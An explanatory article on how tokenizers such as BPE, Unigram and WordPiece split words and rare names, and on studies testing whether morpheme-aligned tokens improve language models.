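# How tokenization shapes shortcut learning and knowledge of rare entities

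## How tokenizers cut up words and names

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Another program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into units called tokens and replaces each one with a number, so the model receives numbers instead of letters or words. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, or a single character or byte. The model learns a list of values, called an embedding, for each token, and whatever it computes about a word starts from the embeddings of that word's tokens.

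Most common words are a single token, while rare words, especially rare names, tend to be split into several. Researchers disagree about how much it matters where the splits fall. Some hold that a tokenizer should split words into their meaningful parts, so that what a model learns about one word carries over to related words. Others suspect that a model knows less about names that are split, or that the pieces themselves lead the model to guess wrong.

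### Tokens, vocabularies and morphemes

A tokenizer's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, usually some tens of thousands of entries and sometimes more than 200,000. There are often several ways to split a string into tokens from the same vocabulary. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) gives the example of "Hello world", which becomes the numbers 13586, 137 and 255 when split as Hell + o + world, and 320, 7363 and 255 when split as H + ello + world. A model receives these as two different inputs and has to learn from its training text that they represent the same words.

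Giving every word its own token fails because new words never stop appearing. Shakespeare's works contain about 31,000 distinct words, and a trillion-word collection from Google contains 13 million, even without words that occur fewer than 40 times (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The number of distinct words, |V|, roughly follows |V| = kN^β, where N is the length of the text and k and β are constants. Estimates of β often fall between 0.44 and 0.56, so a hundred times more text brings about ten times more distinct words. Grammatical words like "of" soon stop adding to the count, but new names and technical terms keep appearing, and most of them are rare. A named thing, such as a person, place or drug, that appears rarely in the training text is called a long-tail entity, after the long, flat tail of a graph that ranks names by how often they occur.

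A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammar. "Fox" is one morpheme, and "cats" is two, "cat" and "-s". The core of a word is its stem (Jurafsky and Martin write "root"), and an affix attaches before the stem as a prefix or after it as a suffix. "Walked" has the stem "walk" and the affix "-ed", and "carefully" has the stem "care" and two affixes, "-ful" and "-ly".

English words are fairly easy to split this way. Some other languages are harder to split, and some have many more morphemes per word. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early estimate that ranges from 1.1 morphemes per word in Vietnamese to 3.7 in Greenlandic. Turkish affixes have fairly clear boundaries, but a single Russian ending can express case, number and noun class at once, and it can't be divided into a separate part for each. Arabic interleaves roots with vowel patterns, so some of its morphemes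 are not continuous stretches of letters.

### Byte-pair encoding

Nearly all current language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to split words for machine translation. BPE starts with every word split into single characters. It then counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever that pair occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size its designer chose.

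Suppose a corpus contains only three words: "walked" 5 times, "talked" 4 times and "walks" 3 times. The pairs a + l and l + k both occur in every word, 12 times each, and the program breaks the tie by choosing a + l.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | walked (5) | talked (4) | walks (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | w a l k e d | t a l k e d | w a l k s |
| 1 | a + l | 12 | w al k e d | t al k e d | w al k s |
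| 2 | al + k | 12 | w alk e d | t alk e d | w alk s |
| 3 | e + d | 9 | w alk ed | t alk ed | w alk s |
| 4 | alk + ed | 9 | w alked | t alked | w alk s |

There is another tie at the third merge, between e + d and alk + e, but the choice doesn't affect the result. If the program joins alk + e, the fourth merge adds the d and produces "alked" anyway. After four merges "walked" is split into w + alked, whereas a linguist would split it into walk + ed. The program doesn't form the stem "walk" because w + alk occurs 8 times and the competing pairs occur 9 times.

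If "walks" occurs 6 times instead of 3 and the other counts stay the same, the first two merges don't change, but w + alk now occurs 11 times and becomes the third merge. The fourth is e + d, with 9. The tokenizer then cuts "walked" as walk + ed, at the morpheme boundary. BPE still has no information about grammar. It cuts at morpheme boundaries when the counts happen to favour them, and here three extra occurrences of a different word changed how it cut "walked".

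Once the vocabulary is fixed, the tokenizer splits new text into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Stalked" appears in neither corpus. The first set of merges turns it into s + t + alked and the second into s + t + alk + ed, so an accident in the counts for one word also changes how the tokenizer splits words that weren't in its corpus.

With two more merges in the second toy corpus, "walks" and then "walked" become single tokens, so there is no longer a question of where to cut them. This happens to frequent words generally. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, cite an estimate that over 90 percent of common words are single tokens, so disputes about where to cut mostly concern rarer words. In the first corpus, "ed" is in the vocabulary but no word uses it, because the fourth merge absorbed every instance. Bostrom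 and Durrett (2020), in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*, found the same in a real BPE vocabulary. Common English suffixes had their own entries, but the tokenizer almost always merged them into their neighbours. An affix's presence in a vocabulary is therefore no evidence that a model ever receives it as a separate token.

### Unigram and WordPiece

Kudo's alternative, the Unigram tokenizer, drops the list of merges. Each token in the vocabulary has a probability, and the tokenizer considers every possible way to cut a word and takes the one whose token probabilities have the highest product:

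P(x₁, x₂, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

Say the vocabulary holds "walked" with probability 0.0004, "walk" with 0.010, "ed" with 0.060, "w" with 0.002 and "alked" with 0.001 (the numbers are invented, and other tokens take up the rest of the probability). The candidate cuts then score as follows:

- walked: 0.0004
- walk + ed: 0.010 × 0.060 = 0.0006
- w + alked: 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002

The tokenizer picks walk + ed. If "walked" were a little more common, with a probability of 0.0008, the tokenizer would keep the word whole. Every extra piece multiplies the score by another number below one, so a split into many pieces scores well only if the pieces are very common. Affixes often are very common, which is the main reason Unigram tends to find them.

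Kudo's method builds its vocabulary by removing strings from a large set, whereas BPE starts with small units and merges them. It estimates each candidate string's probability from the corpus, then calculates how much less probable the corpus would be without that string. It discards the candidates whose removal makes the least difference (a fifth of them at a time, in Kudo's example) and repeats until the vocabulary is small enough. It always keeps single characters so that any word can still be written. Meister (2025), in *UnigramLM*, contrasts this with BPE's greedy merging, explaining that Kudo's method favors the segmentation that makes the whole corpus most probable.

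On real words, Unigram's splits mostly look better than BPE's. Bostrom and Durrett's BPE tokenizer cut "tricycles" into t + ric + y + cles, while their Unigram tokenizer cut it into tri + cycle + s. *MinGram* (Land, 2026) lists "spaceship" as sp + aces + hip under BPE and space + ship under Unigram, but it also lists "outspoken" as out + spoken under BPE and outs + po + ken under Unigram. Like BPE, Unigram relies on frequency and has no built-in rules of English.

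WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's early language model BERT, builds its vocabulary by merging pairs, as BPE does. But in the usual formulation it divides each pair's count by the product of the counts of its two parts, which favours merging pieces that rarely occur apart. In the first toy corpus it would merge e + d first, because e and d appear there only as "ed".

### Putting morphemes in on purpose

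One way to make a tokenizer morphology-aware is to have a separate program, either a dictionary-based analyzer or a statistical one, split every word into morphemes, and then train an ordinary tokenizer on the split text. *MorphTok* (2025) does this for Indian languages. The method works with any tokenizer, and *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses it with both BPE and Unigram. The analyzer also has to run on new text so that the text is split the same way as the training data, and its mistakes carry over into the tokens.

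The other way is to leave the text whole and forbid certain merges. *MorphBPE* (Asgari, El Kheir and Sadraei Javaheri, 2025) runs BPE as usual on a training corpus with marked morpheme boundaries, but blocks any merge whose result would span a boundary. In the first toy corpus, this prevents alk + e and alk + ed. The four merges become al, alk, ed and walk, and "walked" is split into walk + ed even with the unfavourable counts. Fanar, a language model built mainly for Arabic, uses MorphBPE.

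This design works with existing software because the finished tokenizer is an ordinary list of merges. But the boundaries are no longer available after training, so even with its four good merges, the toy tokenizer will cut "wed" as w + ed, as if "ed" were a past-tense ending.

*MoVoC* (2025) applies the same rule to Amharic and Tigrinya and shows the problem on real data. It took its boundaries from 10,293 segmented Amharic records and 6,692 Tigrinya ones, and these led training to reject 335,638 merges in Amharic and 104,964 in Tigrinya. Even so, the constrained tokenizer cut one sample word only after the third character, as plain BPE did. The word's true boundaries are after the first and second characters.

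### Scoring the cuts

Morphological alignment is how closely a tokenizer's cuts match true morpheme boundaries. Researchers usually measure it with boundary precision, the share of the tokenizer's cuts that are correct, and boundary recall, the share of true boundaries that the tokenizer found.

Vemula and colleagues give the example of a Telugu word with true boundaries after characters 6 and 8. Plain BPE cut it after 4 and 6. One of its two cuts is right, so precision is 0.5, and it found one of the two true boundaries, so recall is also 0.5. Unigram cut the word only after 6, which raises precision to 1.0 and leaves recall at 0.5. Low precision means too many wrong cuts, and low recall means too many missed boundaries. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, combines them into one score. Vemula and colleagues found that alignment mattered less to performance than the choice between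 BPE and Unigram.

These scores can be generous. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026), a study of Arabic tokenizers, also uses a stricter measure that counts only morphemes recovered whole. The BPE cut of the Telugu word scores zero on this measure because none of its pieces (characters 1–4, 5–6 and 7 to the end) matches a true morpheme (characters 1–6, 7–8 and 9 to the end).

How a test treats single-token words matters even more. Precision is undefined for a word with no cuts, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. MorphScore, a widely used alignment test, leaves such words out. Bostrom and Durrett kept them in and weighted every word by its frequency. Their recall for English was very low, at 12.9 percent for BPE and 20.1 percent for Unigram, with precision at 38.6 and 62.2 percent. They attribute the low recall largely to common words that have several morphemes but only one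 token. The same tokenizer can therefore score poorly or decently depending on whether the test counts uncut words, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) used MorphScore to measure the tokenizers of several released models. Meta's Llama 3 had a precision of 0.37 in Catalan, 0.10 in Afrikaans and 0.07 in Armenian, while Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.38, 0.12 and 0.19. These scores are low, but the test itself lowers some of them. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), a study of Irish, reports that MorphScore at first divided each word into at most two parts and now allows three, and that critics say this ignores the boundaries between suffixes in languages like Turkish. If a word has five morphemes, a cut at a real boundary may therefore count as an error.

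### Shared pieces or a token of its own

The argument for splitting words into meaningful parts is that the model can reuse what it learns about each part. If "-ed" is always a separate token, every regular past-tense verb in the training text helps train the same embedding, and the model can apply what it has learned to a verb it has never seen. Bostrom and Durrett argue that when an affix has its own token, the model can record its meaning once. If the tokenizer instead merges the affix into "alked" and many similar tokens, the model has to record that meaning again for each one.

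In 2015, Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words in their German training data and judged that most could be translated piece by piece: 56 were compounds, 21 were names, and a few were loanwords or words with transparent affixes. They expected no gain from splitting words into pieces that mean nothing on their own.

The names in that list differ from the compounds, though. A translator can copy an unfamiliar surname or respell it in another alphabet using only its pieces, without any idea who the person is. But the translator can't learn from any part of the name when the person was born or what they did.

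The pieces also carry associations from other text. If a tokenizer split the surname of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, into love + lace, the model would start from two embeddings trained mostly on text about affection and fabric. The sharing of pieces that helps a model make sense of "stalked" would also let it guess about Lovelace. Sometimes such associations help, as when a drug name ending in "-cillin" suggests an antibiotic. The model can then answer correctly without having learned anything about that particular drug. A cue that usually gives the right answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test is a shortcut, and it fails on names that break the pattern.

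A single-token name avoids this. Only text that mentions the name trains its embedding, though everyone with that name shares it. But if the name never occurs in the training text, its embedding holds nothing useful, and the model can't fall back on familiar parts as it could with a split name, though those parts can also mislead it. This happens because the tokenizer and the model are often trained on different text. In Land's English experiments, 172 tokens in the BPE vocabulary appeared less than once per ten million tokens of the model's training text.

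The benefit of giving a string its own token is hard to measure because vocabularies favour frequent strings, so a name with its own token is usually one the model has read many times. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) addressed this by comparing strings that only just made it into a vocabulary with strings that only just missed. In models of 850 million parameters, which are small by current standards, a string with its own token was about 2.7 times as probable as it would have been in pieces. In much smaller models, the factor reached 17. These figures measure how readily a model produces the string. Whether the model also knows more about the thing the string names is harder to determine, because names without their own token are mostly rare, and a model has little text from which to learn about a rare name however the tokenizer splits it.

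## The case for cutting words at their morphemes

Reusable stems and affixes should help a model most with words it has rarely or never seen. "Finalize" occurs thousands of times in English Wikipedia, so a model can learn what it means however the tokenizer cuts it. "Tribalize" doesn't occur there, so a model has to infer its meaning from the pieces. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* lists thirteen studies that link better alignment to better performance, but describes the evidence as still inconclusive.

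### Stored words and computed words

*Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021) made an early case for cutting words at their morphemes. It started from research on how people read complex words. A reader may retrieve the meaning of a whole word from memory or compute it from the stem and affixes. In one family of theories, readers do both, computing the meaning only when they find none stored.

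Hofmann and colleagues argue that BERT works the same way, using verbs in "-ize" as examples. "Realize" has its own token, so its embedding can store the meaning. WordPiece splits "mobilize" into mob + ili + ze, but the word occurs 6,904 times in English Wikipedia, the main source of BERT's training text, so the model can store the meaning of that sequence elsewhere in its weights. "Templatize" never occurs in Wikipedia, so BERT has to compute its meaning from te + mp + lat + ize, where only the last piece is a morpheme.

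They therefore expected the position of the cuts to matter a great deal for computed words and much less for stored ones. On this view, a token can contain several morphemes as long as every cut falls on a morpheme boundary. For example, "tribal" + "ize" is acceptable even though "tribal" contains two morphemes.

The title refers to how WordPiece splits "superbizarre". It joins the "b" of "bizarre" to "super", so BERT receives "superb", a word of praise, as the first token and only fragments of the stem after it.

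To test the hypothesis, they collected complex words from Amazon reviews (239,727 words), scientific papers (97,410) and Reddit (85,362), and labelled each word by the texts it came from. Words found mostly in one- and two-star reviews counted as negative, and those found mostly in four- and five-star reviews as positive. The labels in the other two datasets separated physics from computer science and entertainment forums from discussion forums. In each dataset they kept only the third of the words that leaned most strongly toward each label. They trained BERT on 60 percent of the words to predict the label of each word on its own, and tested it on words outside that set. The task is hard even for people, who got between 71 and 78 percent right on samples of 100 words.

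They trained two versions of the same pretrained model. One received words as WordPiece splits them, and the other, DelBERT, received them split into stem and affixes. Both used the same vocabulary. They also trained a version that received only the stem and another that received only the affixes, with a meaningless filler in place of the rest. The table gives F1 scores on the test words, averaged over 20 training runs.

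| What the model received | Amazon (positive or negative) | Papers (physics or computer science) | Reddit (entertainment or discussion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem and affixes (DelBERT) | 0.639 | 0.723 | 0.701 |
| WordPiece cuts (BERT) | 0.624 | 0.700 | 0.664 |
| Stem only | 0.573 | 0.697 | 0.684 |
| Affixes only | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.596 |

DelBERT gained between 1.5 and 3.7 points. On Reddit, a model given only the stem beat the one given the whole word split into WordPiece's pieces. Stems matter less for sentiment because a prefix can reverse it. For example, "un-" makes "amusing" negative and "biased" positive.

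The results by frequency fit the hypothesis best. DelBERT did better than BERT on words that occurred up to 500 times. Above that, the two models did about equally well on papers and Reddit, and BERT did better on Amazon. If cuts aligned with morphemes were simply better input, DelBERT should have done better at every frequency.

DelBERT also gained more on words with prefixes than on words with suffixes, 2.3 points of accuracy against 1.3. WordPiece broke up the stem in about 90 percent of the prefixed words but only half of the suffixed ones, partly because its vocabulary has separate entries for a string at the start of a word and the same string inside one, and many stems have only the first kind. For example, BERT's vocabulary contains "microsoft" as the start of a word, but WordPiece cuts "antimicrosoft" into anti + mic + ros + oft. The WordPiece models gave the correct label, computer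 science, an average probability of 0.013, while the DelBERT models gave it 0.936. WordPiece cut "overseasoned" into overseas + oned, and the probability of the correct label, negative, was 0.219 with the WordPiece models and 0.956 with the DelBERT models.

Newer models still have trouble with this distinction between the start and the inside of a word. In *Unlike “Likely”, “Unlike” is Unlikely*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) found that it causes large language models to handle some affixes poorly and makes it harder for them to form new words. The largest models partly overcome the problem because their embeddings for the two versions of a string are aligned, but only morphological cuts brought accuracy close to perfect. Researchers disagree about how far models can recover meaning from bad cuts in general.

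DelBERT's input also contained added characters, though. It received "applausive" as applause + ive, with an "e" added to the stem, and a hyphen after every prefix so that the stem counted as the start of a word. A tokenizer for a model that writes text can't add letters like this, because its tokens have to turn back into the original string. Some of the gain may therefore come from repaired spelling. But BERT was pretrained entirely on WordPiece's cuts, so DelBERT had to deal with sequences it had seldom seen. A model that received aligned cuts from the beginning might gain more, and the newer studies test this by training models from scratch.

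### Why a lower loss can belong to a worse model

Several of those studies compare models by their loss. The loss on each token in a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A token given a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and less probable tokens have higher losses. The sum of the losses over a text measures how improbable the whole text is under the model.

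Researchers usually report the average loss per token. That works for two models with the same tokenizer, but it fails when the tokenizers differ, because they divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Take a passage of 100 characters:

- Tokenizer A cuts it into 25 tokens, and its model loses 2.4 nats on each, or 60 nats in total.
- Tokenizer B cuts it into 30 tokens, and its model loses 2.1 nats on each, or 63 nats in total.

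Model B has the lower loss per token but is the worse model of this text. Its total loss is 3 nats higher, so it gave the passage a probability about 20 times lower (e³ ≈ 20).

Two models can have different losses per token even when they assign the same probability to the same text. Suppose one model gives "walked" a probability of 0.01 as a single token, for a loss of 4.6 nats. A second model, whose tokenizer splits the word, gives "walk" a probability of 0.02 and then "ed" a probability of 0.5. The losses on the two tokens are 3.9 and 0.7 nats, so the total for the word is also 4.6, but the average is 2.3 nats per token, half the first model's. Morphology-aware tokenizers usually produce more tokens than plain BPE, and the extra ones are often endings that are easy to predict, so loss per token makes models with these tokenizers look better than they are.

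The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that the tokenizer can't change, such as the number of characters or bytes in the text:

bits per character = (loss per token in nats) ÷ (characters per token × ln 2)

The factor ln 2 converts nats to bits. If one tokenizer's tokens are 3 percent shorter than another's, its model must have a loss per token more than 3 percent lower to count as an improvement. The problem remains even when both tokenizers have the same vocabulary size, because two vocabularies of 50,000 entries can cut a text into different numbers of tokens. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the loss per token, so it has the same flaw.

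### Models trained from scratch

Asgari and colleagues tested MorphBPE, the version of BPE that blocks merges across morpheme boundaries, on the same kind of model as today's chatbots, but much smaller. They trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters in English, Russian, Hungarian and Arabic, once with plain BPE and once with MorphBPE. The smaller models processed about 6 billion tokens and the larger ones about 20 billion. Within each language, both tokenizers had the same vocabulary size, from 24,000 entries for Hungarian to 96,000 for English and Arabic.

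They first measured how consistently words that share a morpheme also share a token, and words that share a token also share a morpheme. On a scale from 0 to 1, MorphBPE raised this score from 0.13 to 0.87 in Hungarian, from 0.00 to 0.66 in Arabic, from 0.07 to 0.45 in Russian and from 0.00 to 0.24 in English. Training loss was also lower with MorphBPE in all four languages and at both model sizes, with the largest reductions in the languages with richer morphology.

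The first version of the study, from 2025, reported that loss per token and treated losses as comparable whenever the vocabulary sizes matched. But MorphBPE produced slightly more tokens per word, so part of the reduction could have come from dividing the loss among more tokens. The study also chose vocabulary sizes by how well the tokens matched morphemes, and those sizes may not suit plain BPE equally well. The version that Asgari and colleagues published in July 2026 addresses the first problem with statistics on token length, which show that materially shorter tokens don't explain the gains. It also adds results on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test in many languages, where the models with MorphBPE did significantly better in morphologically rich languages such as Russian and Arabic. Of the studies that trained generative models from scratch, this one offers the best support for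 cutting words at their morphemes.

The Turkish evidence on loss supports the opposite conclusion. In *Morpheus*, Şakar (2026) built a tokenizer around a small neural network that reads a word letter by letter and estimates the probability of a morpheme boundary between each pair of adjacent letters. The network learned mainly from the output of Morfessor, a statistical program that finds morphemes without human labels, and partly from an objective that rewarded it for placing words with the same root close together.

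Morpheus's cuts matched morphemes more closely than those of four other tokenizers, with an alignment F1 of 0.61 against 0.35 to 0.44 for BPE, Unigram, WordPiece and byte-level BPE. Of 20 words with rare or technical roots, such as the Turkish for "catalysts", it split 14 exactly right, while the best of the other four split 9. The sample is small, but this is the kind of generalization the theory predicts for words where frequency gives a tokenizer little help.

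Şakar then trained one model of about 58 million parameters on each tokenizer's output, for the same number of steps. The model with Morpheus had a loss of 3.83 nats per token, 21 percent lower than the 4.86 with byte-level BPE. But Morpheus's tokens were also 23 percent shorter, averaging 3.81 characters against 4.97. Measured in bits per character, the model with aligned tokens was 2.8 percent worse, at 1.451 against 1.411. Unigram (1.416) and ordinary BPE (1.425) also did better than Morpheus. WordPiece had the lowest figure, 1.380, but its tokens don't record whether a punctuation mark touches the word before it, so its model had less to predict.

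An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result, ranking Morpheus first among the tokenizers that can reproduce their input exactly. In that experiment, the program dropped punctuation and very long words from Morpheus's tokens but still divided the loss by the number of characters in the full text. Şakar corrected the error, reran the experiments and withdrew the claim.

The corrected comparison is still rough. All the models processed 164 million tokens, but because Morpheus's tokens are shorter, its model trained on 624 million characters and the byte-level BPE model on 815 million. Each model was trained only once, and all were still improving at the end. The gap might shrink with equal amounts of text, though the curves showed no sign that longer training would close it.

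The same reversal appears in Spanish, along with better results on other tests. Táboas García, Przybyła and Wanner (2025), in *Exploring morphology-aware tokenization*, trained one BPE tokenizer on Spanish text already split into morphemes and another on the raw text, each with a vocabulary of 50,000 entries. Like BERT, the model learned by filling in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. It was trained on 16 gigabytes of Spanish web pages.

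Táboas García and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.61 for the model with aligned tokens and 10.11 for the one with plain BPE, and they also report results per byte. They write that the choice of metric doesn't affect their conclusions, which is true when they compare variants that share a tokenizer. But the order of the two tokenizers reverses per byte. The table shows this next to the Turkish result, with the Spanish perplexities converted to nats.

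| Study | Measure | Plain or byte-level BPE | Aligned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Şakar, Turkish | nats per token | 4.86 | 3.83 |
| | bits per character | 1.411 | 1.451 |
| Táboas García and colleagues, Spanish | nats per token | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| | bits per byte | 0.657 | 0.781 |

Lower is better in every row. The Spanish figures need more caution because a model that uses the text on both sides of a gap doesn't assign a probability to a whole text, so its bits per byte are only approximate.

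Tests that score answers instead of tokens avoid the problem entirely, and here the Spanish model with aligned tokens did better every time.

| Test | Plain BPE | Aligned tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| Predicting a random word in a passage | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| Grammatical agreement | 86.4 | 92.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (translated set) | 73.3 | 74.2 |
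| The same task, written in Spanish | 65.6 | 66.6 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 77.6 | 80.1 |

The agreement test checks whether the model gives a higher probability to a word that matches its noun or subject, for instance in gender or person, than to one that doesn't. The 6.2-point gain on this test is large, but most of the gains on sentence meaning are small. The one-point gain on the inference set written in Spanish amounts to about ten of its 967 questions, and the similarity test has only 156 pairs.

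The two models also trained differently, which weakens the comparison. The plain BPE model trained with random tokens hidden. The model with aligned tokens trained with a chosen token hidden together with the rest of its word, so that it couldn't use the end of a word to fill in the middle. When it trained with whole words hidden instead, it scored only 74.5 on agreement, 12 points below plain BPE. The choice of what to hide changed its score by 18 points, about three times the gap between the tokenizers. Táboas García and colleagues chose the method for plain BPE by its perplexity and bits per byte, and they ran the agreement test only on that version of the plain BPE model. A plain BPE model trained the same way as the winning model might have closed some of the gap.

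Text split into aligned tokens also takes longer to process. The Spanish tokenizer produced 1.45 tokens per word instead of 1.12, and training took 91 hours instead of 53. Morpheus needed 30 percent more tokens than byte-level BPE for the same text, and its model took 1.8 times as long to generate it.

### Sharing endings between related languages

Cutting words at their morphemes should help most in languages with little text, because most of their word forms are rare in the training data. *Tokenization and Morphological Fidelity in Uralic NLP* (Xu and Kim, 2026) compares BPE, Unigram and overlap BPE on Russian and five languages of the Uralic family, which includes Finnish and Hungarian. Overlap BPE trains on two languages at once and prefers merges that are frequent in both. It has no information about morphemes, but related languages often share endings, and Xu and Kim argue that it therefore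 preserves affixes that plain BPE breaks up or absorbs.

Their test was part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels every word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The program trained first on a language with more data and then on the target language. These are the accuracies of the simpler of their two taggers, in percent:

| Target language (first language) | BPE | Unigram | Overlap BPE |
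|---|---|---|---|
| North Sámi (Estonian) | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Hungarian (Estonian) | 81.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Komi-Zyrian (Russian) | 67.4 | 74.0 | 72.1 |

Overlap BPE performed best for North Sámi and Hungarian, but Unigram performed best for Komi-Zyrian. Xu and Kim attribute this exception to grammar. Komi-Zyrian strings separate endings together, while Russian fuses them, so the two languages share few affixes even though both use the Cyrillic alphabet.

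The gains were largest for words that take many endings. In North Sámi, the F1 for adjectives rose from 0.517 with BPE to 0.644 with overlap BPE trained alongside Finnish, while punctuation stayed above 0.99 with every tokenizer. This fits the case for cutting at morphemes, but Xu and Kim don't measure how often the cuts fall on morpheme boundaries, so only examples support the link between better tagging and better alignment.

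Overlap BPE may instead have done better because its shared tokens, whether or not they were morphemes, let the tagger reuse what it had learned from the first language. With plain BPE and Unigram, the scores in North Sámi are identical to four digits whether the tagger started with Finnish or Estonian, and the same holds for Hungarian. Such exact matches would be unlikely if the taggers had learned something useful from the first language. The experiment was also small, with a vocabulary of 5,000 entries and only 397 training sentences for Komi-Zyrian, and Xu and Kim leave open whether the benefit would hold at the vocabulary sizes of large language models.

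### Grammar and word meaning, not facts about entities

Cutting words at their morphemes helps most on tasks that depend on a word's internal structure, such as judging the sentiment of an unfamiliar derived word, checking whether an adjective agrees with its noun, or identifying the part of speech of a heavily inflected form. The gains are smaller on broader tests. The main exception is MorphBPE's results on reading comprehension in Russian and Arabic, but the passages in those tests contain the answers, so a model can answer without having learned any facts about the people or places mentioned.

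None of these five studies tests a model on facts about named entities, such as where a person was born or what a drug treats. A few of their results involve names. In North Sámi, Xu and Kim's tagger identified proper nouns with an F1 of 0.589 using BPE, 0.504 using Unigram and 0.680 using overlap BPE trained alongside Estonian. But a program can recognize that a word is a name from its ending or its place in the sentence without any information about who or what it refers to.

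Şakar ran a similar test, using the word embeddings that Morpheus produces as a by-product to label names in Turkish text as people, places or organizations. These embeddings reached an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.79 for those of BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT. BERTurk scored higher mostly because it uses the rest of the sentence and Morpheus's embeddings don't. A more relevant problem for names is that Morpheus can't distinguish the letters q, w and x, because Turkish doesn't use them. Şakar notes that it cuts foreign names less well as a result.

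In the Spanish test of predicting a passage's last word, many answers were English names that the translation had left unchanged. Táboas García and colleagues added the version with random words to reduce the influence of those names. The model with aligned tokens gained 6.2 points on the original version and 4.1 on the added one, so the names didn't obviously hurt it. But the task tests whether a model follows the passage, and the study doesn't report results for names separately.

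"Antimicrosoft" is the closest example to a test of what a model has learned about an entity. BERT had associated Microsoft with computing, but it lost that association when WordPiece split the name in a way that had rarely appeared in its training data. Splitting the word at its morpheme boundary kept the name whole and restored the association. This only helps when the name has its own token, which rare names usually lack.

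Hofmann and colleagues' theory predicts that aligned cuts help little with rare names. A model has to store a fact such as a birthplace, and they expected the cuts to matter least for stored words. Their results on frequent words supported this. Drug names are an exception, because an aligned cut would keep an ending like "-cillin" in one piece. That should make the correct inference easier, but it might also make the model more likely to use the shortcut.

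## The case that the algorithm and vocabulary size matter more

Most of the comparisons so far are between a morpheme-based tokenizer and plain BPE. A rival view is that a model's performance depends more on the algorithm that builds the vocabulary and on the vocabulary's size, and that alignment with morphemes is largely a by-product of those choices. If so, alignment should predict little about performance among tokenizers that share an algorithm, and forcing a good algorithm to follow morpheme boundaries could even make performance worse.

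### Seventy-two small models

The main evidence comes from Telugu, a South Indian language whose words often carry several endings. Vemula and colleagues trained 72 small BERT-style models on Telugu, Hindi and English, with 10 million sentences per language. Each model had 8.5 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and trained for 175,000 steps with the same settings. The vocabularies had 8,192, 16,384 or 50,277 entries. Some tokenizers worked on raw text, and others on text already split into morphemes, either by Morfessor, the statistical program that also trained Şakar's Turkish tokenizer, or, for Telugu only, by a morphological analyzer written for the language.

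They also trained models on single characters, on whole words, and on whole morphemes from Morfessor or the analyzer. In the word and morpheme models, an "unknown" marker replaced anything outside the vocabulary. They then fine-tuned every model three times on each task. The tasks were classifying texts, labelling sentence structure (parts of speech, names, and grammatical links between words), and judging similarity. These are the overall averages for Telugu.

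| Tokenizer | Text first split by | 8,192 entries | 16,384 entries | 50,277 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | nothing | 66.02 | 64.49 | 65.65 |
| BPE | nothing | 66.40 | 64.95 | 65.78 |
| BPE | Morfessor | 68.16 | 67.11 | 67.29 |
| BPE | analyzer | 67.70 | 66.68 | 65.58 |
| Unigram | nothing | 73.32 | 74.83 | 77.29 |
| Unigram | Morfessor | 73.72 | 74.09 | 75.64 |
| Unigram | analyzer | 73.93 | 74.39 | 74.27 |
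| Whole words | nothing | 66.04 | 66.41 | 70.40 |
| Whole morphemes | Morfessor | 65.26 | 66.21 | 70.19 |
| Whole morphemes | analyzer | 63.87 | 63.89 | 67.79 |

Every Unigram model beat every BPE model. Splitting the text with Morfessor first raised BPE's scores by 1.5 to 2.2 points, but it helped Unigram only at the smallest vocabulary size. At the largest vocabulary size, Unigram lost 1.7 points with Morfessor and 3 with the analyzer. Giving each morpheme its own token follows morphology as closely as a tokenizer can, but it left the model at least 7 points behind plain Unigram.

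These figures come from the preprint. In the version published in December 2025, Vemula and colleagues keep the main findings and describe the Hindi and English results as preliminary.

To measure alignment, they extracted 634 Telugu words with derivational endings and 7,458 with inflectional ones from the analyzer and checked the segmentations by hand. They then dropped the words that tokenizers kept whole, which left about 2,000. Across the 18 BPE and Unigram tokenizers for Telugu, the rank correlation between alignment F1 and overall average performance was 0.474 (p = 0.047), where 1 means the two orderings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The linear correlation was weaker, at 0.332, and not significant.

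A correlation of that size could come from the algorithm alone. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* found that Unigram tends to align better than BPE across 17 languages, and in Telugu every Unigram model also scored higher. If all nine Unigram tokenizers aligned better than all nine BPE ones, and alignment made no difference to scores within either group, the rank correlation would still be about 0.75.

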